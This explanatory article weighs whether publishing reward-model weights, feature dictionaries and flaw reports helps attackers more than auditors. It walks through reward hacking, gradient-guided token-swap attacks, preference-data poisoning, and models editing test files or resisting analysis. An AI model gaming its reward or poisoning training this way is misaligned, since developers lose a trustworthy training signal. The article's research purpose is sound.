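# Do public interpretability tools for reward models make reward hacking easier?

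## Reward models, reward hacking and what a public tool reveals

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, an estimate of how much people would like the answer. AI developers train chatbots and other language models to produce answers that score highly, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The estimates are sometimes wrong in a consistent way. A model trained on them can then drift towards answers that score well without being helpful, and a person who knows the pattern can write such answers on purpose.

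Researchers have begun to publish tools for looking inside reward models. Some release a model's parameters, which anyone can use to calculate how a change in the text would change the score. Others release a catalogue of the text properties that the model's internals respond to. Auditors and people who want to exploit the model both want this information because it helps them find out what the model really rewards. The question is how much uplift the tool gives exploiters, meaning how much more they can do, or how much less effort they need, than without it, and whether open auditing repairs enough flaws to outweigh that uplift.

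Researchers disagree about how risky it is to publish interpretability tools. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal computations of neural networks, call interpretability techniques "inherently dual-use". For example, if developers monitor a model by watching a publicly known set of internal signals, attackers may write inputs that do not trigger those signals. The survey advises researchers to weigh the harm before they publish detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour, and to work with developers on a fix first. It does not consider these risks a reason to restrict interpretability research, because openness lets outsiders replicate results and find failures that would otherwise stay hidden. *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability*, an essay that borrows from debates in biosecurity, is more optimistic. It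 argues that such tools favour defenders when people use them correctly, with exceptions for some tools. *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* describes a similar disagreement in AI research more broadly, between researchers who want more restraint in releasing code and results and others who want active publication. It calls the issue the "security value of disclosure".

How these general arguments apply to reward models depends on what a given tool contains, who uses it, and what that person could already do. The last factor is easy to forget, but people always have some capability without the tool. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe an ongoing dispute in which auditors ask for more access to models and companies resist, citing trade secrets and privacy. They also point out that people can reverse engineer characteristics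 of a model just by querying it.

### How a reward model gets its scores

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) explain the conversion in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*. The last component of a language model turns the model's internal state into about 50,000 numbers, one for each word or word fragment that could come next. The developer replaces this component with one that produces a single number, the score. The score is meaningless until the developer trains the model on human preferences, which annotators provide by comparing pairs of answers to the same prompt and marking the one they prefer.

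The usual training rule is the Bradley–Terry loss, which Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, write as

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the answer the annotator chose, $y_r$ the rejected one, and $r_\phi$ the score given by a reward model with parameters $\phi$. The function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so $\sigma$ of the score difference can serve as the predicted probability that a person would choose $y_c$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. If the chosen answer scores one point higher than the rejected one, the predicted probability is about 0.73 and the loss on that pair is about 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to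 1.31. Training adjusts $\phi$ to reduce the average loss.

The loss depends only on differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding five points to every answer's score leaves the loss unchanged, so a score of −7 can be judged only against the scores of the alternatives. Studies of attacks on reward models therefore tend to report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which a bad answer outscores the answer it is compared with. The loss also contains no information about why an annotator preferred an answer. Any property that tends to separate chosen from rejected answers will help reduce the loss, whether or not the annotators cared about that property.

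### How a policy learns from the scores

Developers then train a language model, called the policy, against these scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers would like to maximise a "ground truth" reward that encodes what people actually want, but they have no access to it, so they use the reward model as a stand-in. The paper notes that a developer can pick a publicly available reward model instead of training one. In that case, a public tool for examining that model is also a tool for examining the developer's actual training target.

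The policy $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, is adjusted to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the average score of the answers $y$ that the policy produces. The second is a penalty for drift. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from that of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model before this stage of training, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. For example, an answer that has become ten times more likely than it was at the start loses about $2.3\beta$ from its score. The penalty helps preserve abilities the model acquired earlier. It also discourages strange answers, because an answer the starting model would almost never have given must become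 many times more likely before it is common.

During training, the policy generates several answers, the reward model scores them, and an update to $\theta$ makes the better-scoring answers more likely. In the standard set-up, the policy receives only the score from the reward model, so it has score-only access (also called black-box access), like a person who can submit text and see its score. Weight access, or white-box access, means having the reward model's parameters $\phi$. Someone with these parameters can compute the model's internal activations for any text. They can also compute the reward gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input would raise the score fastest, which can save an attacker much guessing.

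### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. For example, suppose annotators chose the longer of two answers in most pairs because it usually contained more of what they had asked for. Length then predicts their choices, so the reward model learns to give longer answers higher scores. A policy that learns to restate the question before answering and repeat the answer afterwards will score higher without helping the reader.

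In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe the general problem as a gap between the true objective $r^{*}$ and the measured objective $\tilde r$, written $\Delta(x,y) = r^{*}(x,y) - \tilde r(x,y)$. Hacking occurs when training shifts the policy towards answers that raise $\tilde r$ and lower $r^{*}$. They link this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Early in training, a high score tends to go with quality. Harder optimisation moves the policy towards kinds of text that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial correlates of quality such as length, flattery or an authoritative tone can dominate the score. Ordinary accuracy figures can miss this because, as Razin and colleagues observe, benchmarks test a reward model on a fixed set of answers, while training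 applies it only to what the policy currently writes.

The term "reward hacking" covers more than exploiting a reward model. A grader is anything that scores a policy's output, and it may be a reward model, a language model acting as judge, or a set of automatic tests for code. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in language model evaluation, warns against pooling the exploitation of a learned reward with the exploitation of tests or tampering with a program's environment. The warning is sound here because a model that edits a test file has found a flaw in software, and how often models do this is weak evidence of how often they will find a flaw in a reward model trained on human preferences.

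### Features, and the dictionaries that list them

Inside a reward model, each layer represents each piece of text as a list of $d$ numbers, the activation $h$. Single entries in that list are hard to interpret, because one entry often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features: directions in the space of activations that tend to respond to one recognisable property of the text. A common tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features drawn from a large set:

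$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(h - b)\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b.$$

The encoder, on the left, subtracts a learned offset $b$ from the activation $h$ and multiplies the result by a matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ to give one number for each of $M$ features, with $M$ much larger than $d$. TopK keeps the $K$ largest numbers and sets the rest to zero, which gives the feature strengths $z$. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is one feature's direction. The decoder, on the right, multiplies these directions by their strengths and adds them up to give $\hat h$, which should be close to $h$. Training minimises the squared error $\|h-\hat h\|^2$. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2025) built reward models for safety judgements and trained an SAE on them, using 16,384 features with 64 active at a time. Other designs replace the hard limit with a penalty on the total activity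 $\|z\|_1$ in the loss.

Both versions of the training produce numbered directions without names, and neither uses information about meaning or reward. To name a feature, researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly and ask a language model what they have in common. The feature dictionary is the full set of features, often with these labels. Zhang and colleagues print sample entries from their dictionary. The entry for feature 58353 includes the label "Calculations and programming", some extracts that activate the feature (the end of a worked chemistry problem, a remark about reusable code) and a weight of $+8.01\times10^{-4}$.

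An exploiter would look at that weight, and how easy it is to get depends on the model. Zhang and colleagues built the SAE into the reward model, so the score is $\sum_i z_i w_i$, the sum of each feature's strength times its weight, which gives each feature's effect directly. An ordinary reward model has more layers between the features and the score, so somebody must measure the effect by experiment. Riggs and Brinkmann did this by deleting a feature from the activations and recording how the score changed. Doing this for all 32,000 features in a layer would have been slow, so they used gradients to estimate every effect roughly and then tested the top 300 by deletion. Barez and colleagues caution that a feature can have a coherent human interpretation and still play no causal part in the model's later computation, so a label without a measured effect could mislead an attacker as easily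 as an auditor.

### Five levels of disclosure

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts an auditor's access to a model into levels, from queries alone, through partial views of the internals, to full access to the weights. It adds a separate category for documents such as the developer's own test findings. Similar categories work for what a publisher might release about a reward model.

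| Level | What is public | What a reader can do with it | Useful without the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scores | Submit text and compare the numbers | Yes |
| 2 | Weights, and so gradients | Compute activations and the reward gradient for any text, fine-tune a copy, train an SAE | Not applicable |
| 3 | Unlabelled feature dictionary | Break activations down into numbered features | Hardly |
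| 4 | Dictionary with labels and measured effects | Look up which properties of text raise or lower the score, and by how much | In part |
| 5 | Written report of known flaws | Read which errors someone has already confirmed | Yes |

The levels differ in who can use them. An unlabelled dictionary is close to useless without the model, because the encoder needs activations as input and only the model can produce them. Someone who has the weights could train their own dictionary, given the computing power and the text, so a published one only saves them work. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs on about a billion tokens (words or word fragments), and labelling it took further work. Labels with measured effects and written reports are in ordinary language, so using them doesn't require the weights. "The score rises with length" is just as usable by someone who can only submit text, or who cannot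 even see the scores.

Developers can also give auditors access without making it public. Casper and colleagues describe interfaces that let an auditor run gradient-based methods on a model without being able to copy it, secure rooms on the developer's premises, and contracts like those that bind financial auditors. The fair comparison for an open tool is therefore often a closed audit with the same access, which would find many of the same flaws and reveal fewer of them to outsiders, but would also involve fewer auditors.

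### Who could exploit a reward model

An outsider may want to game a system that uses a reward model. The system might generate several answers and return the one with the highest score, or admit documents to a collection only if they score above some threshold. The outsider sees at most the scores, and often only the final decision, and gains if a bad text outscores a better one. How much a public tool helps the outsider depends mostly on whether it describes the reward model in use. If the operator picked a public model, the outsider can develop an attack on their own copy, with full access to the weights and unlimited attempts. If the model is private, the outsider has to hope that an attack developed on a related public model will also work on the private one. Outsiders also face no drift penalty, unlike a policy, so they can submit gibberish.

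Data poisoning means altering training data so that the model trained on it fails in a chosen way. It requires a different kind of access, the ability to change preference data, for instance by swapping which answer in a pair counts as the preferred one. The target is a reward model that nobody has trained yet, so the poisoner cannot observe its scores or gradients. A dictionary for an existing model trained on similar data can still help by showing which pairs teach the behaviour the poisoner wants to damage. Shi and colleagues rank preference pairs by how much more strongly safety-related features respond to the chosen answer than to the rejected one. Discarding pairs from the bottom of that ranking is meant to clean the dataset, and reversing the labels of pairs at the top is meant to poison it. They write in their impact statement that the method could serve as a "blueprint" for more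 sophisticated attacks. Their poisoning method aims to harm safety with little visible harm elsewhere. It should be compared with choosing pairs at random or by the size of the score gap, since neither requires a dictionary.

Unlike the other parties, the policy can exploit a reward model without intending to. The reward model affects it only through the updates that follow each score, which make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Publishing the weights changes little here, because a developer who trains a policy already has the reward model and could use its gradients or features in training. Publication can still affect policies through text, since labels and reports of flaws can end up in the data on which later models train, or in the prompt of a model that can search the web. Barez and colleagues raise a related worry that sufficiently capable models may learn to resist analysis once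 interpretability methods of any kind are online.

How much such text would add depends on what the policy would have found without it. A training run scores an enormous number of attempts, so the policy will probably discover padding or flattery by chance. A description could matter most for hacks the policy would almost never produce by chance, because an answer is scored only if the policy samples it.

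## What gradients and feature dictionaries add in theory

To find changes that raise a text's score, someone who can see only the reward model's scores has to make each change and submit the result. Access to the weights lets them estimate the effects of millions of changes without trying them.

### Estimating every token swap at once

A language model converts each token of its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Let $e_i$ be the embedding of the token at position $i$ in an answer, and let $g_i$ be the gradient of the score with respect to that embedding, which gives the slope of the score in every direction around $e_i$. Replacing the token with another token $v$ then changes the score by approximately

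$$\Delta_{i\to v} \;\approx\; g_i^{\top}(e_v - e_i), \qquad g_i = \nabla_{e_i}\, r_\phi(x,y).$$

The formula multiplies the gradient by the change in embedding, as if the score changed along a straight line from the old embedding to the new one. Suppose embeddings had only two entries, with the current token at $(0.2, 0.1)$ and a gradient there of $(3, -1)$. A replacement at $(0.5, 0)$ would raise the score by about $3 \times 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.0$, and a replacement at $(0.1, 0.4)$ would lower it by about 0.6.

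*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced this estimate to fool text classifiers by changing single characters. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applies it to reward models that score steps of mathematical reasoning. The method estimates how much the score would drop if a token were replaced with a padding token that has almost no meaning, and uses that drop to measure the original token's contribution.

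With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are 6.4 million ways to replace one token in a 50-token answer. Computing every effect exactly would take 6.4 million forward passes, or runs of the model from text to score. The gradient estimate avoids this, as the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) explains. A single backward pass, from the score back to the input, produces $g_i$ for all 50 positions and takes about as much computation as one or two forward passes. Multiplying these gradients by the embeddings of all 128,000 tokens ranks every swap. For a model with 8 billion parameters and embeddings of 4,096 numbers, this multiplication needs only about a fifteenth of the arithmetic of a forward pass. The searcher then runs the model on, say, the 256 most promising swaps to get their exact scores. At 100 forward passes a second, this takes under three seconds, while checking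 all 6.4 million swaps would take nearly 18 hours.

One swap rarely turns a bad answer into a winning one, so attackers make many in succession. Ebrahimi and colleagues keep the $b$ most promising texts at each step and extend them for $r$ steps, which takes on the order of $br$ forward passes and as many backward passes. Trying every swap at every step would multiply the forward passes by the text length and the vocabulary size. With ten texts and ten steps, their method takes about 100 forward and 100 backward passes, while trying every swap would take 640 million forward passes.

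### Why the real saving is smaller

These ratios exaggerate the benefit, because nobody searches by trying every swap. Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024) calculate in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* that a 30-token passage from a vocabulary of 32,500 can take about $10^{135}$ forms. Any search examines only a tiny fraction of them. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) attack reward models in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* by testing 256 candidate texts per step. One version of the attack uses the reward gradient to choose the candidates. In the others, a separate language model suggests plausible replacements, or a program makes typing errors and shuffles or repeats words. Every version uses 256 forward passes per step, so the gradient can help only by supplying better candidates. The next section describes experiments that measure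 how much this helps.

Random search can find good swaps without gradients. The best of 256 random swaps falls, on average, in the top 0.4% of all swaps. If one swap in 100 would raise the score, a random batch of 256 has a 92% chance of containing at least one of them. If only one in 10,000 would, the chance drops to 2.5%. Gradients should therefore help most when useful swaps are rare, for example when developers have already hardened the reward model against easy attacks.

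The estimate is also crude. *GlitchMiner* (2024), which searches for tokens that make language models malfunction, notes that such approximations are most accurate close to their starting point, and swapping one token for another may move the embedding a long way. Su and colleagues compared the estimated ranking of swaps with the true ranking for models that score documents in a search engine. The gradient identified the best swap 9% of the time and came within the top ten 58% of the time. Picking at random from 32,500 tokens would find the best one about 0.003% of the time, so even a crude estimate is very informative.

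Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, found noisier gradient estimates in Gemma 2 2B, a small modern language model, when searching for text that strongly activates a chosen SAE feature. When they sampled from the 1,024 token swaps with the best estimates, a swap near the bottom of that group was almost as likely to help as one near the top, although the largest improvements clustered near the top. Sampling without gradients also found many good tokens that the estimates had ranked poorly. Across 486 features, a standard gradient search beat a gradient-free search on 56%, and their hybrid of the two beat the gradient search on 70%. Feature activations are a different target from reward scores, but reward gradients can have the same problem. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, use reward gradients to steer a model as it writes,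 and report that these gradients "can be noisy or semantically inconsistent".

The estimate helps even less when an attacker needs readable text, because an unconstrained gradient search usually produces gibberish. Ebrahimi and colleagues also attacked a sentiment classifier by replacing words only with others of similar meaning and the same part of speech. With one or two replacements, they could fool it on only 2% of the sentences it had classified correctly.

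### What a dictionary adds to the weights

Anyone with the weights of an open reward model can train a feature dictionary for it, so a published one saves them work but gives them nothing they couldn't have computed themselves.

Building a labelled SAE takes a moderate amount of work. Zhang and colleagues ran their billion training tokens through half the layers of a language model. For a model with 8 billion parameters, this takes about $8 \times 10^{18}$ operations, or roughly 11 hours on one data-centre processor running at 200 trillion operations a second. Training the SAE itself adds little computation, because they use only one activation per sentence. Their dictionary for a model of this size has about 65,000 features, and labelling them with GPT-4o, as they did, could take up to 65,000 requests. A determined attacker could afford this. The skill needed to train a good SAE may be a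 bigger obstacle than the cost.

An exception is an SAE trained on text that only the publisher has. An SAE can learn only features that occur in its training text, so one trained on private preference data might reveal properties that an outsider with the weights and some public text would miss.

For a closed reward model, a labelled list gives outsiders new information. They can't train a dictionary without the weights, so they would otherwise have to discover each property by guessing and testing, and they can test only if they can see the scores.

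The extracts printed beside a feature's label can be more useful to an exploiter than the label. One feature in Zhang and colleagues' dictionary is labelled "Ethical considerations" and has a positive weight of $+7.06\times10^{-4}$. One of the three extracts that illustrate it is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." This line has little to do with ethics, and anyone can append it to a bad answer. The weight alone doesn't show how much the line would help, because that also depends on how strongly the line activates the feature.

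### A toy reward with one spurious feature

Suppose a reward model's score is a weighted sum of three labelled features, each with a strength between 0 and 1:

$$r = 1.0\,z_{\text{answers the question}} + 0.5\,z_{\text{gives an example}} + 1.2\,z_{\text{offers further help}}.$$

The annotators didn't care about offers of further help, but good answers in the training data often ended with one. A complete answer with an example and no closing offer scores 1.5. A vague answer that only partly addresses the question has a strength of 0.4 on the feature for addressing the question and 0 on the others, and it scores 0.4. If its author adds a closing offer, it scores 1.6, more than the complete answer.

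An exploiter who reads the list can see that adding a one-sentence offer of help at the end raises the score by 1.2 points, and can confirm this with one comparison. An exploiter with score-only access has to guess. Suppose they list 200 cosmetic changes, and only the closing offer has any effect. Testing the changes one at a time takes about 100 comparisons on average. Because this score is a simple sum, they could instead apply half of the changes at once, see whether the score moves, and keep halving the remaining group, which takes about eight comparisons. A program can make 100 comparisons in seconds, so the list saves very little time here.

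Real reward models are harder to test because the effect of a change varies from prompt to prompt, so the exploiter has to average over many prompts. If the mean effect is 0.2 and its standard deviation across prompts is 1, they need about 100 prompts before the average is two standard errors above zero. Each prompt needs a score with the change and one without it, which makes 200 scores per guess and 20,000 for 100 guesses. About two useless changes would also pass the test by luck. Halving is less practical too, since an answer with 100 cosmetic changes hardly resembles an answer. Still, 20,000 scores is a modest number for someone with a copy of the model or cheap access to it. The list is most valuable when the exploiter's guesses don't include the spurious property, because testing those guesses won't find it.

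Reading a real list also takes more effort than reading this one. It may have tens of thousands of entries, and the reader has to judge which are spurious. Some labels will also be wrong. One experiment in *Early experiments in reward model interpretation* made the labels easier to check by using a reward with known ingredients. The researchers took human sentiment ratings for individual words, from −4 to 4, and rewarded a model for the rescaled sum of the ratings in its text. After training the model on film reviews, they had GPT-4 describe its features and compared the descriptions with the known ratings. Nobody can do this for a reward model trained on human preferences, because the true list of what it rewards is unknown.

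### Three routes from a tool to the policy

A policy in training learns from scores and doesn't use a feature dictionary. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average variance of the scores among the answers the policy gives at the start. Suppose scores differ only because of a hack worth one point, which the policy produces with probability $p$. The variance is then $p(1-p)$. If the hack appears once in a million answers instead of once in a thousand, the variance is about a thousand times smaller and the minimum time is about ten times longer. A public tool doesn't change this minimum unless it changes the training.

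Developers can also train on the reward gradient, which indicates which tokens mattered, whereas an ordinary score rates the whole answer. Wu and colleagues use their token estimates to assign more of the reward or penalty to the most influential tokens in each reasoning step. In one comparison, their method matched the best accuracy of ordinary training in a quarter to a third of the training steps. It still relies on tokens that the policy sampled, so it could help the policy learn a hack faster without suggesting a new one. Lin and Zhang's method can suggest new text, because it inserts tokens chosen using the reward gradient at points where the model is uncertain. Even so, they report less reward hacking than with the common method of generating many answers and keeping the highest-scoring one. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) uses reward gradients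 to train models that write by gradually refining a whole text, and finds that this works better than training on scores alone. It lists reward hacking among the risks. Developers normally have the weights already, so publication mainly adds the technique.

Developers can also build features into the reward. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, reduce a language model's hallucinations by using its internal features as the reward function. Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the work, reports in a summary also titled *Features as Rewards* that the detector supplying the reward still works as a monitor afterwards. A forum post, *goodfire and training on interpretability*, objects that optimisation pressure on an interpretability technique eventually degrades it. In the toy reward, for example, training would favour any text that strongly activates the "answers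 the question" feature, even if the text doesn't answer the question. Similarly, in *When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, a study of robot control, researchers could easily select actions with a much higher reward from SAE features, but the robots didn't succeed more often.

Finally, published findings can enter the policy's training text. A commenter on *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability* assumes, as a worst case, that posting a tool online gives the "battle plan" to a future AI, which will probably have trained on the whole internet. If training on a description of a hack raised the hack's frequency from one answer in a billion to one in 10,000, a training run that samples a million answers would produce it about 100 times instead of almost certainly never, and the updates could reinforce it. But the later model would have to apply the description to its own situation, and its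 reward model would have to share the flaw. This route should matter most for flaws that are widespread but little known. Many reward models share the bias towards long answers, for example, but descriptions of that bias are already all over the internet.

### Testing the defender's advantage

In *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability*, Marius Hobbhahn argues that most interpretability research does more to make AI safe than to make it powerful. He draws an analogy to biosecurity, where researchers who make a virus more dangerous in order to study it create a definite threat but may not get a vaccine. A vaccine against a whole family of viruses protects people without requiring a new virus. He uses "offence" to mean research into AI capabilities, so his argument needs checking before anyone applies it to the exploitation of reward models.

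Several of his reasons also apply to reward models. Interpretability doesn't require researchers to create a new capability, and a dictionary likewise describes flaws that the reward model already has. A gradient search is closer to the virus example because it produces a working attack. Interpretability tools can also be used before deployment, so a developer can examine a reward model before training any policy on it. Hobbhahn also considers interpretability roughly necessary for alignment but only useful for capabilities. Something similar holds for reward models, because an exploiter can rely on scores and a policy can find flaws by sampling, but an auditor looking for flaws that nobody has thought of has few alternatives to interpretability tools.

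His main reason is that new understanding improves alignment immediately, whereas turning it into capabilities takes further work. That reasoning is harder to apply to reward models, because the exploiter can often act immediately. Someone who reads that closing offers raise the score can add one within a minute. The developer may have to collect new preference data, retrain the reward model, check that nothing else has broken, and then retrain the policies that learned from the old scores. Zhang and colleagues' design makes the repair much easier. In the toy reward, setting the third weight to zero removes the flaw at once. Zhang and colleagues tried this kind of edit on a safety feature, and it raised the scores of safe answers while leaving other scores largely unchanged.

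Hobbhahn also concedes that detailed knowledge of one specific phenomenon may give defenders almost no advantage over attackers, and he suggests sharing some results only with a select group. By that reasoning, a written report of a single unfixed flaw is among the riskier things to publish, which is a problem computer security has dealt with for a long time.

There is also an imbalance that his essay doesn't address. A defender has to repair every serious flaw, and an exploiter needs only one. Suppose a reward model has 20 serious flaws. Let $q$ be the probability that the defender repairs a given flaw in time, and $s$ the probability that an exploiter finds it if it is still there. If the flaws are independent, the exploiter ends up with at least one usable flaw with probability

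$$P = 1-\big(1-(1-q)\,s\big)^{20}.$$

The values below are invented to show how the timing of repairs and the choice of who gets the tool affect the result.

| Who uses the tool | $q$ | $s$ | $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.5 | 0.1 | 64% |
| Everyone, after the defender has used it to make repairs | 0.9 | 0.4 | 56% |
| Everyone, before the defender can make extra repairs | 0.5 | 0.4 | 99% |
| The defender only | 0.9 | 0.1 | 18% |

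Compared with having no tool, publication reduces the risk only if the defender's extra repairs outweigh the exploiter's extra discoveries, so that $(1-q)s$ falls. In this example, a private audit reduces the risk even more. An open audit would match it only if the additional auditors raised $q$ from 0.9 to 0.975.

The calculation understates the benefit to the defender of searching first, because it treats the two searches as unrelated. If the defender has repaired everything that a tool shows, an exploiter who uses the same tool finds nothing new. This is plausible for a dictionary, which is a finite list that a defender can work through, but less so for gradients. When Cardoso and colleagues ran a gradient search several times from the same starting text, the runs ended in different places, with a median gap equal to 20% of the highest activation in a reference dataset. A defender could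 therefore run such a search many times and still miss what an exploiter finds.

Gradients can help repair a model's weaknesses, but only partly. When Ebrahimi and colleagues trained a classifier on attacks made with its own gradients, the success rate of a stronger gradient attack fell from 98% to 69%. Training on random character changes reduced it only to 96%. Tamber and colleagues find that training a scoring model against one kind of attack often fails to protect it against others, and that combining several kinds works better.

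Any such repair protects only the people who adopt it. After a developer releases a corrected reward model, other people still have copies of the old weights, and anyone still training with them is exposed to a flaw that is now easier to look up.

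## Attacks on reward models with and without gradients

To find out how much gradients help an attacker, researchers need to attack the same reward model with and without them. Tamber and colleagues come closest to doing this. They took 100 prompts from RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models. Each prompt had one good answer and three bad ones, and every model in the comparison had originally ranked the good answer first. The team then edited each of the 300 bad answers, testing 256 versions per step, until that answer outscored the good one or the attack reached 512 steps.

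### Three sources of edits under one budget

The edits came from typing errors and word shuffling, from the reward gradient, or from ModernBERT, a small language model that fills in missing words. Only the gradient attack needed the reward model's weights.

The table shows how often each attack pushed a bad answer above the good one. The average number of steps is in brackets, with a failed attack counted as 512. Skywork-Reward-V2 is a family of leading open reward models, and the sizes are in billions of parameters.

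| Reward model | Typing errors | Gradient-guided swaps | Language-model swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own, 3B | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 1B | 86.0% (198) | 86.3% (230) | 95.0% (111) |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 3B | 57.3% (347) | 68.3% (308) | 89.7% (180) |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 84.0% (215) | 88.0% (166) | 93.7% (118) |

On the researchers' own model, gradient-guided swaps succeeded on 286 answers and typing errors on 280, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both attacks scored an average of about 25,000 edited versions per answer. Language-model swaps succeeded on 298 answers while scoring half as many versions per answer. Gradients therefore made little difference on this model, and an attacker without the weights could do better with a free language model.

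Gradients helped more on the 3B Skywork model, the hardest to attack, where they beat typing errors by 11 percentage points. This fits the expectation that gradients matter most when useful edits are rare. Language-model swaps still beat gradients on all four models.

In the same experiment, Tamber and colleagues also attacked a model that retrieves documents for a search engine, and there gradients saved many steps. All three attacks succeeded almost every time, but the gradient attack took 16 steps on average, compared with 34 for language-model swaps and 63 for typing errors. It isn't clear why this advantage disappeared on reward models. The retrieval model was much smaller, and the gradient's straight-line estimate may be less accurate in large models. But among the Skywork models, the gradient attack came closest to the language-model attack on the largest one, so size can't be the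 whole explanation.

The attacks in this comparison differ in the kind of edit they make as well as in their use of gradients, so a cleaner test would compare token swaps chosen by the gradient with token swaps chosen at random. The gradient attack also does extra computation at each step, although computing one gradient for each of the 16 texts it keeps would increase the computation by only around a tenth.

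Language-model swaps may also look more effective than they are, because some of them could improve the answer. In one published example, a reward model scored a harmful answer above a refusal after 195 language-model swaps, 371 gradient-guided swaps or 4,295 typing errors. By the end of the language-model attack, the edited part of the answer included a garbled statement that such content wasn't allowed. An attack counts as successful if the edited answer scores higher, whether or not it is still the worse answer.

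No published study seems to measure how much gradients speed up an attack on a given reward model at equal compute. The closest evidence comes from attempts to make the chat model Llama 2 produce harmful text. *PAL* (2024) reports 94% success with gradients and 78% without them after the same number of steps. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) reports 45% with gradients and 42% without them at equal compute.

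The number of versions an attacker can score can matter more than the source of the edits. Tamber and colleagues tested a smaller search only on the retrieval model, using typing errors. Cutting the maximum number of scored versions from about 131,000 to about 8,200 reduced the success rate from nearly 100% to 72%. An attacker who holds a reward model's weights can run the larger search. The gradient attack on all 300 answers took about 24 hours on one data-centre processor, or roughly five minutes per answer. If every version has to go through a company's server, the attacker may not get even 8,200 scores.

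### Hardening a reward model

Tamber and colleagues also trained reward models to resist these attacks. During training, they altered answers with typing errors, gradient-guided swaps or unrelated sentences, and penalised the reward model whenever an altered answer scored higher than the original. Two further methods trained the model to handle harmful changes to the embeddings, or to give paraphrases similar scores. The table shows the attack success rates for their 3B model, trained at medium strength. In the last column, an attack succeeds if inserting an unrelated sentence into the good answer raises its score.

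| Training method | Typing errors | Gradient-guided swaps | Language-model swaps | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Typing errors | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Embedding changes | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 2.23% |
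| All except paraphrases | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Training on typing errors or gradient-guided swaps gave some protection against both, while training on paraphrases hardly helped. Training on inserted sentences almost eliminated that attack and helped a little against the others. No method stopped language-model swaps, but the combined training raised the average number of steps they needed from 49 to 83. It barely changed the reward model's accuracy on ordinary benchmarks, which was 62.9% compared with 63.3%.

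Gradients were more useful for defence than for attack in this experiment. At the highest training strength, 70% of gradient attacks and 95% of language-model attacks still succeeded against a model hardened with typing errors. Against a model hardened with gradient-guided swaps, 42% and 90% succeeded. The two models resisted typing errors equally well. A developer can do this kind of hardening without publishing anything, but publishing the weights lets other people do it if the developer doesn't.

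An attacker with enough attempts will often succeed even against a hardened model, so a high success rate doesn't mean that hardening failed. On the retrieval model, strong training against typing errors cut that attack's success rate from 72% to 9% under the small budget, but only from nearly 100% to 78% under the large one. Hardening therefore protects best against outsiders with few attempts. Publishing the hardened model's weights would remove much of this protection, since anyone could then search for as long as they liked.

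The researchers then trained policies on the hardened reward models. A policy trained on the combined model drifted less from its starting point than one trained on the ordinary model. Gemini 3 Flash, a language model used as a judge, also preferred its answers slightly more often. With the stronger of two drift penalties, the judge preferred the combined model's policy in 46.1% of comparisons and the ordinary model's in 39.9%, and the rest were ties. With the weaker penalty, the figures were 46.3% and 42.6%.

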